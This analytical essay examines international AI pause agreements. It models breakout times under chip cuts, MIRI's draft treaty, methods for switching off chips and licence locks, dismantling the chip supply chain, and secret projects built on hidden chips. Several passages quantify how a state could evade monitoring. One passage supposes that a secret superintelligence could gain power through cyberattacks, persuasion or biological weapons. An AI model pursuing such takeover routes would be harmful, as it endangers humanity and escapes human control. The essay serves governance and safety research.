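To make breakout ten times as long, an agreement would have to remove 90% of chips if only a training run were left, about 96% under the fivefold rule, and 99% under the square-root rule. A breakout would probably include both research and a run. Suppose a state needs six months of research and then a one-month run. With 90% of its chips gone, the research would take 19 months under the square-root rule and the run would take 10. With 99% gone, the research would take 60 months and the run 100. Very deep cuts therefore make the training run the main obstacle, even for a state that at first needed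 far more time for research. The state could respond by looking for methods that need a smaller run.

Economists have not settled how strongly research depends on chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They can in one version of the model, but in another, which accounts for how large frontier models have become, extra researchers are of little use without extra chips. Removing chips would slow a breakout much more in the second case. It might also slow one considerably in the first case if the researchers are AIs, because AIs need chips to run.

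Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also consider the evidence mixed. Much depends on whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs. If small experiments can reliably predict what works at full scale, a state with few chips could still do useful research. If they can't, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

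Chip cuts are less effective in Gan's main example, because the follower can learn from the leader without using computing power. Removing 44% of the follower's research chips slows its own research by 25% under the square-root rule, and lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. In the simple formula with u = 3.9, a 99% cut in the follower's chips slows its own research tenfold but lengthens the catch-up time only from 12 months to about 28.

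This probably understates the effect of deep cuts. A company that copies a rival's training method still has to train a model with it, which would be slow with 1% of its former chips. But better security at the leader's labs could well add as much time as a moderate cut in chips, and the leader could introduce it without anyone else's agreement.

### Doubts about the dates

Month 18.9 follows from assumed values and is not a forecast. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, and the cost of monitoring is equally hypothetical. Small changes to the assumptions can also move the date a lot. If the leader would win 55% of control in a race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the last date would fall to month 10.8. At 60%, it would be month 2.9.

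The assumed risk of a race matters even more. The game uses a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the scenario behind the rest of the model implies 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather wait than restart, even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to work, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. If Gan instead assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe for a single country developing at full speed, the threat works from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. In both cases, the agreement holds for a much shorter time than in the main example.

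Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, which seems generous because the leader's chips multiply too. If the leader's breakout were decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, the last date would be month 12.4. It would stay at month 18.9 only if the leader needed at least 15.5 months of progress.

In the model, the catch-up time can also fall towards zero as chips accumulate. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more, and more chips may not shorten every step. If a breakout required a new run of that length, the window would stop shrinking at around three months. A state could perhaps avoid this by improving an existing model through post-training, though nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

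The most important assumption may be that overtaking a frozen rival is decisive, although it is not enough to win in Gan's own simulation. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader pauses for the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen model. With nobody left to copy, the follower then relies on its own research, which runs at 13% of the leader's speed. After restarting, the leader is still the first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout therefore succeeds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example for a cyberattack or to extract concessions.

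For an agreement meant to prevent a particular level of capability, it makes more sense to measure the time until a cheater reaches that level. Gan's formula for equal rivals can give this time if the dangerous model is the one at the end of the scale, which takes 18 months to reach at full speed. Breakout would then take 18 months at the start of the pause, 11.2 months after a year and 6.5 months after two. Inspectors would have more time than in the main example but would still lose almost two thirds of it in two years.

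## Halts that gather chips in monitored sites or switch them off

A pause can last longer if governments control the chips as well as the research. The most detailed plan for this is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. Member countries would keep their chips and could still run existing AI models, but they would have to put nearly all the chips under inspection and switch off any that inspectors could not check.

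The treaty aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A "dangerous model" under the treaty therefore means a superintelligence, although the treaty's limits would stop development well before that point.

### The limits on training

New training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using models from before the treaty, however large, but could give them no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

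These limits are far below the compute used to train current models. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the proposed maximum, and Grok 4 about 500 times. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

The limits are this low mainly because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence needs. Developers can measure a model's abilities only after they have trained it, which may be too late, so the limits have to be based on something they can calculate beforehand. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the driver should brake hard.

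MIRI also wanted to allow for better methods. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and MIRI suspects the true rate is higher. It assumed the treaty would take effect one to two years after publication. At the threefold rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would by then produce a model about as good as one that took 3×10^24 to 9×10^24 FLOP in 2025.

The limit on further training of existing models is lower than the limit on training new ones because many existing models are already public. Governments can't stop people from running a model they have downloaded, but Scher and colleagues think governments can stop anyone from using a large cluster to change it substantially. The lowest limit, 10^22 FLOP, is high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident.

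The authors call their numbers guesses, and other groups have guessed very differently. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which cap training runs. The caps range from 10^24 FLOP, in MIRI's proposal, to 10^27 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, repeats the original figures.

### Which chips owners would have to declare

Owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. A cluster of that size is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. At 40% utilisation, it performs

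16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

or about 2×10^23 FLOP a year. It would need about five years to reach the maximum of 10^24. Scher and colleagues give a figure of two years because they assume 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation. The treaty counts 8-bit operations in full, so two years is the safer figure for deciding whether a small cluster could break the rule.

The limit on further training is easier to break. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could train an existing model for another 10^23 FLOP in about six months, or in 73 days under the paper's assumptions. This matters if post-training is the shortest route to a dangerous model.

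A lower threshold would catch more violations but would be harder to enforce. MIRI admits that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s even now. Owners would have 120 days to declare their clusters, but under MIRI's timetable the authorities would have two years to find the smallest ones. MIRI expects clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents to be monitored on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100.

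The definition has changed once, to make it harder for a cheater to spread one training run over many small clusters, each below the limit, and connect them through the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) requires owners to also declare any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of cheating this way and forces the cheater to use five times as many sites.

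### The same chips, but a faster response

Consolidation does not reduce the number of chips a state could seize. Most data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are and remain privately owned, with inspectors and cameras added. Owners of smaller clusters would move their chips into larger facilities and use them remotely. A government that expelled the inspectors would still have all of these chips. With the chips they held in late 2025, the five largest American owners would need two days for a training run of 10^27 FLOP and China would need 26 days, the same as under a training cap.

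Scher and colleagues write that consolidation limits "breakout potential" because it makes the chips easier for other states to monitor and disable. They describe breakout as an attempt to build a superintelligence before anyone can stop it, so their phrase covers the response as well as the cheater's speed. If we consider the two separately, consolidation shortens detection and response but leaves breakout time almost unchanged.

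Other parts of the treaty do affect breakout time. A ban on some research would slow the discovery of better methods. The treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, could also limit chip production to replacements and modest growth. But the limit is optional, and both countries would have to agree to it. Without it, the chip stock could keep growing and the time to respond would shrink, as in Gan's model.

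States would also keep their old models, which could make breakout very quick. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, a state could give an existing frontier model 10^25 FLOP of further training, 100 times the legal amount, in about three days. It is unknown whether this would produce a superintelligence, but the state could try it without a new main training run.

The low training cap of 10^24 FLOP helps most against secret misuse of declared chips. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10^27 FLOP and someone starts training it on 100,000 chips, which would take 290 days. The run would exceed the low cap after seven hours, but it would stay under a cap of 10^26 FLOP for 29 days. The lower cap therefore gives inspectors almost a month more to catch the violation.

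The treaty's formal response could be too slow for an open breakout. A country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, which the country must allow within 24 hours. The Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. Even without a veto, it could take six days to get inspectors in, while the American run of 10^27 FLOP would take two days.

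The authors took most of this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation, and they accept that even five days may be too long. In an emergency, states could skip the procedure and use sabotage or military force against the project. The inspectors already working at declared sites would not need the Council's permission, and both countries would run their own intelligence operations. Detection could therefore be fast, but the speed of the response depends on what other states are willing to do.

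### Where the chips are and who guards them

A hypothetical example shows how much the arrangements at the site matter. A state has one million H100-equivalents. To build a dangerous model, it needs 60 days for research and post-training, plus 29 days for a main training run of 10^27 FLOP. The other parties respond by trying to stop the project.

| Arrangement | Breakout time | Detection | Response | Margin |
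|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap without inspectors | 89 days | 30 days | 90 days | −31 days |
| Monitored sites at home, chips running | 89 days | 1 day | 60 days | 28 days |
| Monitored sites at home, power off | 99 days | 1 day | 60 days | 38 days |
| Servers in monitored storage at home | 149 days | 1 day | 60 days | 88 days |
| Sites in another country, which can cut the power | 89 days | 1 day | 2 days | 86 days |

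Adding inspectors alone turns a negative margin positive without changing breakout time. Moving the sites abroad increases the margin almost as much as putting the servers into storage, and people could keep using the chips.

The 60-day figure is the weakest part of the example because it depends on sanctions, sabotage or force stopping the project within two months. If the cheater has nuclear weapons and no other country dares to attack its data centres, the response may never succeed, and inspectors in the cheater's own country would provide only a warning. A site abroad would then be much safer, because the host country could shut down the chips without attacking anyone.

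The treaty requires that inspectors be able to reach every large cluster within 12 hours from an airport with international flights, but it does not require sites abroad. Scher and colleagues mention data centres in third countries as an option for governments worried that a country might withdraw, since others could then confiscate or destroy the equipment. Plan A relies on a similar idea.

A host country might side with the cheater, give way to threats or take the chips for its own breakout. A host with few chips of its own could become a major AI power overnight by seizing a million that belonged to someone else. Splitting the chips among several hosts would reduce this danger, though each host would then need inspectors and guards.

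Guards matter less if a country's chips stay on its own territory. Under the treaty, foreign inspectors can refuse to approve a training run, but the local government still controls the building. Foreign guards could slow a seizure and make it impossible to mistake for a technical dispute, but they could not hold a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia against the host country's army.

MIRI's draft also makes legal withdrawal hard. It requires 12 months' notice, instead of the four that Finke recommends, and during that time the withdrawing state would have to destroy its declared chips or send them to places approved by the Council. A government planning to cheat might ignore these rules, but it could no longer withdraw lawfully while keeping its chips running to prepare a breakout.

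### Ways to disable chips without destroying them

The treaty lets chips run only while inspectors can confirm that nobody is using them for forbidden work. If inspectors can't confirm this, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. No government has switched off its AI chips under an agreement, so every restart time in this comparison is an estimate.

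| Method | What inspectors can check | Readiness | Restart against the other parties' wishes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Electricity, heat, cameras, seals on switches | Possible now | Hours to two weeks |
| Slow the connections between chips | Cables, network equipment, data traffic | Possible with minor changes | Days to several weeks |
| Move servers into storage | Serial numbers, seals, cameras | Possible now, but slow to carry out | Three weeks to three months |
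| Add licence locks to existing chips | Lock installation, licence records | Months for a weak version, one to two years for a better one | Unknown |
| Build licence locks into new chips | Chip design, factory, random samples | Years away | Possibly never with the same chips |

Cutting the power is the simplest method. A site with a million H100-equivalents should draw about a gigawatt. If 1% of its chips secretly kept running, they would use 10 megawatts, which inspectors should notice at a site that is supposed to be idle. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of data-centre inspections and site-wide controls as "high", meaning they see no technological obstacle.

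Restarting would also be simple. A state would need to restore electricity and cooling, replace failed parts and test the network. It could start experiments on the first working chips while technicians got the rest running. If inspectors had also removed the electrical transformers, the restart would have to wait for replacements, which could take months. After a halt of several years, the state might have lost many of the people who knew how to run the site.

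Chips that are switched off probably wear out more slowly than chips in use. In the earlier calculation for a shrinking chip stock, a breakout became steadily harder as old chips failed. A halt that preserves the chips would lose part of that benefit.

A less drastic method is to leave the chips running but slow the connections between them, since training needs much faster connections than inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Customers could still use finished models, but the groups could not work together efficiently on a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology if inspectors had access to the site. A state could undo it by replacing cables and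 network equipment.

Moving servers into storage lengthens breakout time further. Inspectors would record each serial number, seal the racks and watch the building. They could draw on nuclear inspection, where the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of centralising chips as only "medium" because it would take significant effort.

A state putting servers back into an intact data centre might need between a few weeks and three months, about as long as CoreWeave needs to install new ones. Building a new data centre would take about four months even at the record pace Finke reports. An army in a hurry might beat the commercial record, though mistakes in a rushed installation could make the restart longer.

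Licence locks stop the chips unless someone keeps renewing permission, as in Plan A. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security circuits into each new chip. Each circuit has a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on and is used up as the chip works. While the allowance is zero, the circuit blocks a part of the chip needed for ordinary work. To add to its allowance, the circuit generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, which returns a signed licence valid only for that number. The circuit checks the signature before adding to the allowance.

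Petrie estimates that 10,000 of the circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100. The authority could split its signing key so that several countries had to approve each licence. This would give the United States and China a veto over each other's chips without either having to send a signal. A remote kill switch is weaker in this respect because a cheater could block the signal.

The length of the licence would determine how much computing a cheater could do before the chips stopped. If every chip could work on one run, the 14.3 million H100-equivalents of the five largest American owners would perform about 4.9×10^26 FLOP on a one-day licence, about half of a 10^27 FLOP run. To keep the total below 10^26 FLOP, the licence would have to last less than five hours. For China's chips, the same limit would allow a licence of about two and a half days. Petrie suggests that licences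 should last for days, so that a network failure does not shut down legitimate work, but licences that long would be too long for the American chips if a dangerous model needed only 10^27 FLOP.

Locks can also allow a quick lawful restart without making a breakout equally quick. With the other methods, anything that lets governments restart quickly by agreement also helps a cheater. With a good lock, all parties could approve a restart within hours, while a state acting alone would have to defeat the lock or make new chips. Nobody knows how long a government with expert engineers would need to defeat one. Petrie designed his lock mainly to stop secret non-state projects and treats an attack by a government as a harder case.

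Today's chips do not have these circuits. Software updates could add a simpler lock fairly soon, but Petrie warns that sophisticated physical attacks might defeat it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Barnett and colleagues give on-chip controls their lowest readiness rating, which is for technology without working prototypes. A halt that began soon would therefore have to rely on inspectors and power switches.

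Rival governments would also have to trust the locks. In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor, and that the chip would work only if both processors agreed. They also propose randomly selecting one chip in a thousand for detailed testing. If someone had altered 1,000 chips, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, rising to over 99.9% for 10,000 altered chips. Random testing suits the problem well because a breakout needs many chips, provided that the tests can recognise an altered chip.

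The value of a slow restart also depends on how other states respond. If they try to stop the cheater, each week its restart takes adds a week to the margin. If they resume their own development instead, as in Gan's model, they have to restart too. The two delays cancel out if both countries' chips are off and take equally long to restart. A cheater that had secretly prepared its restart would gain a lead.

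### Controls that still work when fewer chips are enough

Better methods may eventually let people train a dangerous model with far less computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that controls on declared chips would still work fairly well then, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. They also conclude that tracking new chips from a few factories would remain workable for some time, and that the search for hidden chips would fail first.

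Their argument for declared chips relies on complete shutdown as a last resort. Every chip is in a controlled building where the operator can cut all the power from one point. Shutdown works equally well whether a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips or 100. Monitoring would be more expensive if fewer chips were needed, because more companies and laboratories would have enough to break the agreement. The conclusion covers only specialised AI chips, and they leave open whether equipment outside the chips can monitor every older chip model that lacks security features.

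Some controls that leave chips running would be less effective. One of the 128-chip groups that Scher and Thiergart describe could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months at 40% utilisation. Slow connections between groups would not prevent that, because the run needs only one group. If 10^23 FLOP were enough for a dangerous model, the group would need only 23 days. Inspectors would have to make the groups smaller, check what the chips are computing or switch them off.

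Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments carry out the controls successfully. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after someone detected a violation. Their conclusion therefore applies best to a company that cheats while its government cooperates. In an open breakout, the government itself would send the inspectors home and turn the power back on.

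### Costs, lost uses and intrusive inspection

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would delay or prevent some benefits of better AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. People could still use existing models, and the treaty's technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

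That reply works better for consolidation than for switching chips off. A cloud company can keep serving customers with inspectors on site. If its chips are switched off, it loses all the income from them, and hospitals and businesses lose services they depend on. In the earlier calculation based on Gan's model, a freeze failed if it used up more than about a quarter of what both countries gained from cooperating. A complete shutdown could easily use up more than that, unless governments feared AI much more than Gan's example assumes.

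Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would also have to show inspectors all of its code and training data. To limit leaks, the draft calls for supervising inspectors' access and forbidding them to take data or storage devices out of the building. Military and intelligence sites could use more automated equipment and admit fewer foreigners. These exceptions seem necessary if governments are to sign, but a cheater would naturally choose such a site for forbidden work. The draft also acknowledges that different rules for different sites might look unfair.

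The treaty centralises AI infrastructure and tracks researchers, so critics may worry that governments would use these powers against their own citizens. The authors accept that this could happen but consider the present course more dangerous. They think a superintelligence under a company's control could give unrivalled power to as few as one to ten people. They would limit abuse by narrowing the inspectors' authority and sharing control among countries.

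Supporters of Plan A object that a limit of 10^24 FLOP would prevent developers from training stronger AIs for safety research. Scher and colleagues answer that the first AIs able to do such research may not be trustworthy or good enough to solve the problem, and that building more capable ones adds to the danger. The disagreement is partly about how hard AI systems are to control, which breakout time doesn't measure.

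The authors also discuss the opposite complaint, that their treaty leaves too many chips in existence. They accept that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories. But they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough, and they doubt that a longer breakout time is worth losing every use of AI chips. Their position is reasonable if other states would stop a great power within weeks. Otherwise, the treaty's margin against an open breakout could be negative even with perfect inspections.

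The case for switching the chips off rather than running them may also grow stronger as models improve. In August 2025 the authors did not think existing models could do much to advance superintelligence merely by running, so inspectors would mainly have to look for training. Once models can do a large share of AI research, inspectors would also have to know what millions of running copies were working on. The authors warn that this might become impossible, in which case their rules would require the chips to be switched off.

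## Dismantling chips and factories, and the secret project that may remain

The deepest kind of halt would destroy AI chips, close advanced chip factories and remove their machines. A state that openly broke such an agreement would have to rebuild an industry before it could train anything, which could take a decade. A secret project with undeclared chips might need much less time to train a dangerous model, which here means a superintelligence, as in Plan A and MIRI's treaty.

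### What governments would dismantle

David Krueger, an AI researcher, proposes this in his April 2026 essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*. He thinks it is feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind, and China's SMIC is further back. TSMC depends on ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use lenses from the German company Zeiss. The main companies are in the United States or friendly countries, whose governments could close them fairly easily if they wanted to.

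Governments would compensate the companies and pay people to hand over unaccounted-for chips, perhaps at well above the market price. The price might need to be that high because governments would have to outbid smugglers and secret projects, the only other buyers if all use of AI chips is illegal. Under MIRI's treaty, by contrast, owners can still earn money from declared chips.

Krueger would also monitor people who had worked in the industry, in case they started again in secret. He thinks this would fall far short of mass surveillance. If governments wait and dangerous AI gets steadily cheaper to build, he thinks they may end up spying on everyone, or bombing data centres after a disaster. Dismantling also becomes less effective with time because chips and the knowledge to make them spread, while publicly available models improve.

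A reader of *AI 2040*'s announcement proposed something similar to answer *AI 2040*'s main objection to Plan S, the near-complete shutdown. Governments would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories, the EUV machines and the equipment for building those machines, and would disperse the engineering teams, so that the race would be slow to resume if the agreement broke down. The reader guessed that rebuilding all this and training cutting-edge models again would take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could revive the agreement. One author replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but was not sure.

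### How long rebuilding would take

The reader did not break the guess into steps. The evidence for the early steps comes mostly from companies that had experienced staff and working suppliers. ASML delivered its first prototypes of EUV technology in 2006, and chipmakers were using it in mass production by 2019. TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build even now, when demand for AI chips exceeds supply.

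The later steps are quicker. Finke takes the data-centre figures in the table from Epoch AI. The training times are for a run of 10^27 FLOP on one million or 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Step | Evidence | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Redevelop EUV machines | About 13 years from ASML's prototypes to mass production | 5 to 10 years |
| Build a chip factory | About three and a half years for TSMC in Arizona | 3 to 4 years |
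| Make a large batch of chips | Several months in the factory, then packaging | 6 to 12 months |
| Build a data centre | 4 months for the fastest so far, 12 months planned for a gigawatt site | 4 to 12 months |
| Main training run | Calculation for 10^27 FLOP | 1 to 10 months |

If a state completed the steps one at a time, breakout would take about 9 to 17 years. But builders could put up the factory while engineers redeveloped the machines, which might leave 12 to 18 months of installation and tuning after the machines arrived. The state could build the data centre while the factory made its first chips, and researchers could work on training methods throughout. With these overlaps, the total is about 7 to 13 years. The state can't shorten it much further, because the factory needs the machines to make chips, and training needs the chips.

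The estimate for redeveloping the machines is the least certain. It assumes that engineers could use old designs, and so work faster than ASML originally did, but that the original teams no longer existed. Krueger stresses that only TSMC as a team, and no individual there, knows how to make its chips. He thinks this is why Chinese industrial espionage, which succeeded in other industries, failed there. Lost know-how could therefore explain much of the difference between 5 and 10 years. More would be lost during the halt as engineers retired or forgot details. Iran's engineers kept their experience with advanced centrifuges after 2018, but a halt of several decades would outlast most careers.

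Breakout time depends heavily on how far the dismantling goes, as the next table shows. The table uses the estimates above and assumes that factories left standing can resume production immediately.

| What governments destroy | What takes the longest | Open breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips only | Making new chips and training on them | 7 to 22 months |
| Chips and advanced factories | Building a factory | 3.6 to 5.8 years |
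| Chips, factories and EUV machines, but not the companies that build the machines | Building a factory | 3.6 to 5.8 years |
| All of these, including the machine builders | Redeveloping the machines | 6.6 to 13.3 years |

Destroying the EUV machines adds almost nothing to breakout time if ASML and Zeiss survive, because they could build new machines while the factory was under construction. Breakout time comes close to the reader's guess only if these companies and their teams are lost.

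A state could also make AI chips without EUV machines. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 chip, introduced in 2020, with older deep-ultraviolet machines, and it is about a third as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision. The V100, from 2017, used a still older process and is about an eighth as fast as an H100. Matching 100,000 H100s would take 800,000 V100s and more than three times as much electricity, which a government in a breakout might accept. If factories with the older machines kept making chips for cars and phones, a state could convert those factories and perhaps break out in a year or two.

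Governments would therefore have to close those factories too, or inspect them closely. Krueger thinks that if a decade of progress in AI hardware were reversed, consumers would lose little besides AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much recently. But a ten-year rollback would leave factories with roughly the technology that produced the V100. One of his readers asked whether he meant to shut down TSMC entirely, and the essay does not settle this. Cuts deep enough to guarantee a breakout time of a decade would probably affect many products other than AI.

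The estimates also assume that one state has to rebuild everything. If ASML's machines survived in the Netherlands, an American breakout would be much quicker with Dutch help. China has far less access to EUV machines but already makes some notable AI chips at home, so it might take the older route. The two countries could therefore have quite different breakout times under the same rules.

Still, if a government broke out openly by rebuilding its chip industry, other states would have years to stop it. Rebuilding in secret would be hard. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that secret factories for frontier AI chips are infeasible today because they would have to be so large and complex.

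### What the extra time is for

A commenter on *AI 2040* objected to dismantling, arguing that even a slow restart after the agreement ends would be much less valuable if AI systems had done no useful work in the meantime. Without AI chips, only people could do alignment research.

The reader who proposed dismantling expects a much longer pause and hopes that the world will become safer by itself. Restarting AI development would be less dangerous if the United States and China were as friendly in 2126 as France and Germany are today, but that is quite a lot to hope for. Others suggested using the time to raise human intelligence through genetic technology. Kokotajlo replied that a general increase would take at least 40 years, even if everything went extremely quickly.

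The longer pause would also be more expensive. The reader thought the immediate financial loss might be no more than twice as large as under Plan A, since Plan A would also crash the stock market. Another commenter replied that delaying enormous economic growth by 100 years seems more than twice as bad as delaying it by ten.

One contributor to the scenario would instead let methods improve but heavily restrict the supply of chips, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This less drastic option resembles Davidson's hardware freeze and would keep some of the industry that dismantling destroys.

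### Chips that nobody declared

A state that had hidden chips before the agreement took effect would not need to rebuild any factories. An agreement's breakout time is therefore either the time needed to rebuild in the open or the time needed to use what inspectors missed, whichever is shorter.

Estimates of the hidden stock vary widely. MIRI expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and guesses they would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to their owners, and investigators could probably trace most of the rest. That would leave around a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

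Smuggling shows how many chips can escape official controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total computing power. Inspectors could not trace these chips through American sales records, but the chips are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, and many could be in ordinary data centres that inspectors would find.

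The next table shows how long a main training run would take if all the hidden chips could work together at 40% utilisation.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Where the number comes from | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Lowest guess by MIRI | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100,000 | Example used by an author of *AI 2040* | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 500,000 | Highest guess by MIRI | 6 days | 58 days | 1.6 years |
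| 1 million | Upper limit from Koopmanschap and Barten | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

If a dangerous model needed only a known recipe and 10^27 FLOP, a state with 500,000 hidden chips could train one in two months, even if everyone else had completely dismantled their factories. The research to find such a recipe would probably take the state much longer, and people who disagree about secret projects mostly disagree about how much longer.

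### Ten years to do one year's work

Plan A examines a branch of its scenario in which China runs a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. In the scenario, inspectors find 98.5% of existing chips, a figure that Astral Codex Ten also applies to China's chips alone. If the 500,000 were the 1.5% of China's stock that inspectors missed, China would have about 33 million chips in total, or a sixth of the scenario's projected worldwide stock of 200 million at the start of 2029.

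A reader was puzzled that the secret project seemed to need until about 2044 to reach superintelligence. The pause takes full effect in early 2030, and in the branch where companies keep racing, superintelligence arrives in 2031. The reader asked why the project would take more than ten years to do one year's work, especially since Plan A makes companies publish their methods.

The authors replied that computing power is a key driver of progress, and that the secret project would have very little of it. About half of the 200 million chips would be doing AI research, 200 times as many as the secret project would have. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one author compared the project with the leading labs before the deal and put the difference at about 30-fold.

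The 30-fold figure gives a rough check on the reply. If each tenfold increase in computing power makes research five times as fast, a project with a thirtieth of the chips needs about 11 years to do one year's work. Under Gan's square-root assumption, it needs only five and a half. Eleven years is close to the authors' timetable, while five and a half would bring the project to superintelligence in the mid-2030s. If published methods already covered half of that work, even the 11 years would shrink to five and a half. The authors recognise this problem, which is partly why Plan A favours more chips over better methods.

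Plan A puts the chance that a secret project would surpass top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10%, compared with a 50% chance that the deal itself fails or degrades. A secret project would also have trouble using the expert-level AIs that the deal permits, because inspectors would monitor what those AIs were doing. By 2040, according to the plan, lie detectors and better verification should make it possible to be very confident that no secret project exists, but inspectors do not have this technology yet.

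Dismantling would change several of these conditions. The secret project would have fewer published methods to copy and no legally available expert-level AIs to misuse, so it might well progress more slowly than under Plan A. It would also face no competition.

### Why a halt makes hidden chips more valuable

This is the main reason Plan A gives for hesitating over dismantling. A secret project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would equal 0.002% of the 5 billion that Plan A allows the United States in 2032. If everyone else had destroyed their chips, the same 100,000 could be most of the AI computing power in the world.

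In one author's scenario for 2040, people have learned to live without advanced computers, and talks on restarting AI safely are making no progress. The secret project has made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient since 2030. It is a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow a few years later.

These gains would be slow by recent standards. A 10-fold improvement over ten years is about 26% a year, and a 100-fold improvement is about 58%. MIRI used a threefold annual gain to set its training limits. Even so, 100,000 chips with methods 100 times as efficient could do the work of 10 million chips with the methods of 2030, and a run that would have taken 290 days would take about three.

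The reader who proposed dismantling was less afraid of secret projects. They argued that governments willing to destroy their own chip industries would be truly afraid of AI, so neither the United States nor China would want to build it, and few others could hide 100,000 chips. They put the chance that espionage would uncover a secret project at over 70%, and thought other governments would very likely bomb it. A superintelligence would also need factories and robots to become powerful, they argued, and a sudden industrial build-up would be easy to notice. Under Plan A, by contrast, a cheater's AI could seize part of a huge robot economy that already existed.

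Another commenter disputed the claim about motives, arguing that even two governments that fear AI can each gain power by building a slightly stronger system than the other. Greater fear would lead them to agree on a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to exceed it. The reader answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them. Neither claim is easy to test, since no two great powers have ever given up a technology this valuable.

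The 70% is only a guess, and it leaves a chance of up to 30% that nobody discovers a project. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely a government is to try and how likely an undetected project is to succeed. If there were a 20% chance of an attempt and a 50% chance of success without detection, the total risk would be 3%. A 3% risk of a superintelligence that could end human civilisation is still high, though it may be lower than the risk under other plans.

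The argument about factories and robots is stronger if the secret AI needs years to turn its intelligence into physical power, and weaker if the AI can use cyberattacks, persuasion or biological weapons, none of which require a large industry of its own. A world with no other advanced AI would have less industry for a cheater to seize, but also fewer AI systems to defend against the cheater.

### Hidden chips wear out

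A secret project could not easily replace its chips after the factories closed. The reader believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use. MIRI also expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall over time, but knows of no good estimates of how fast.

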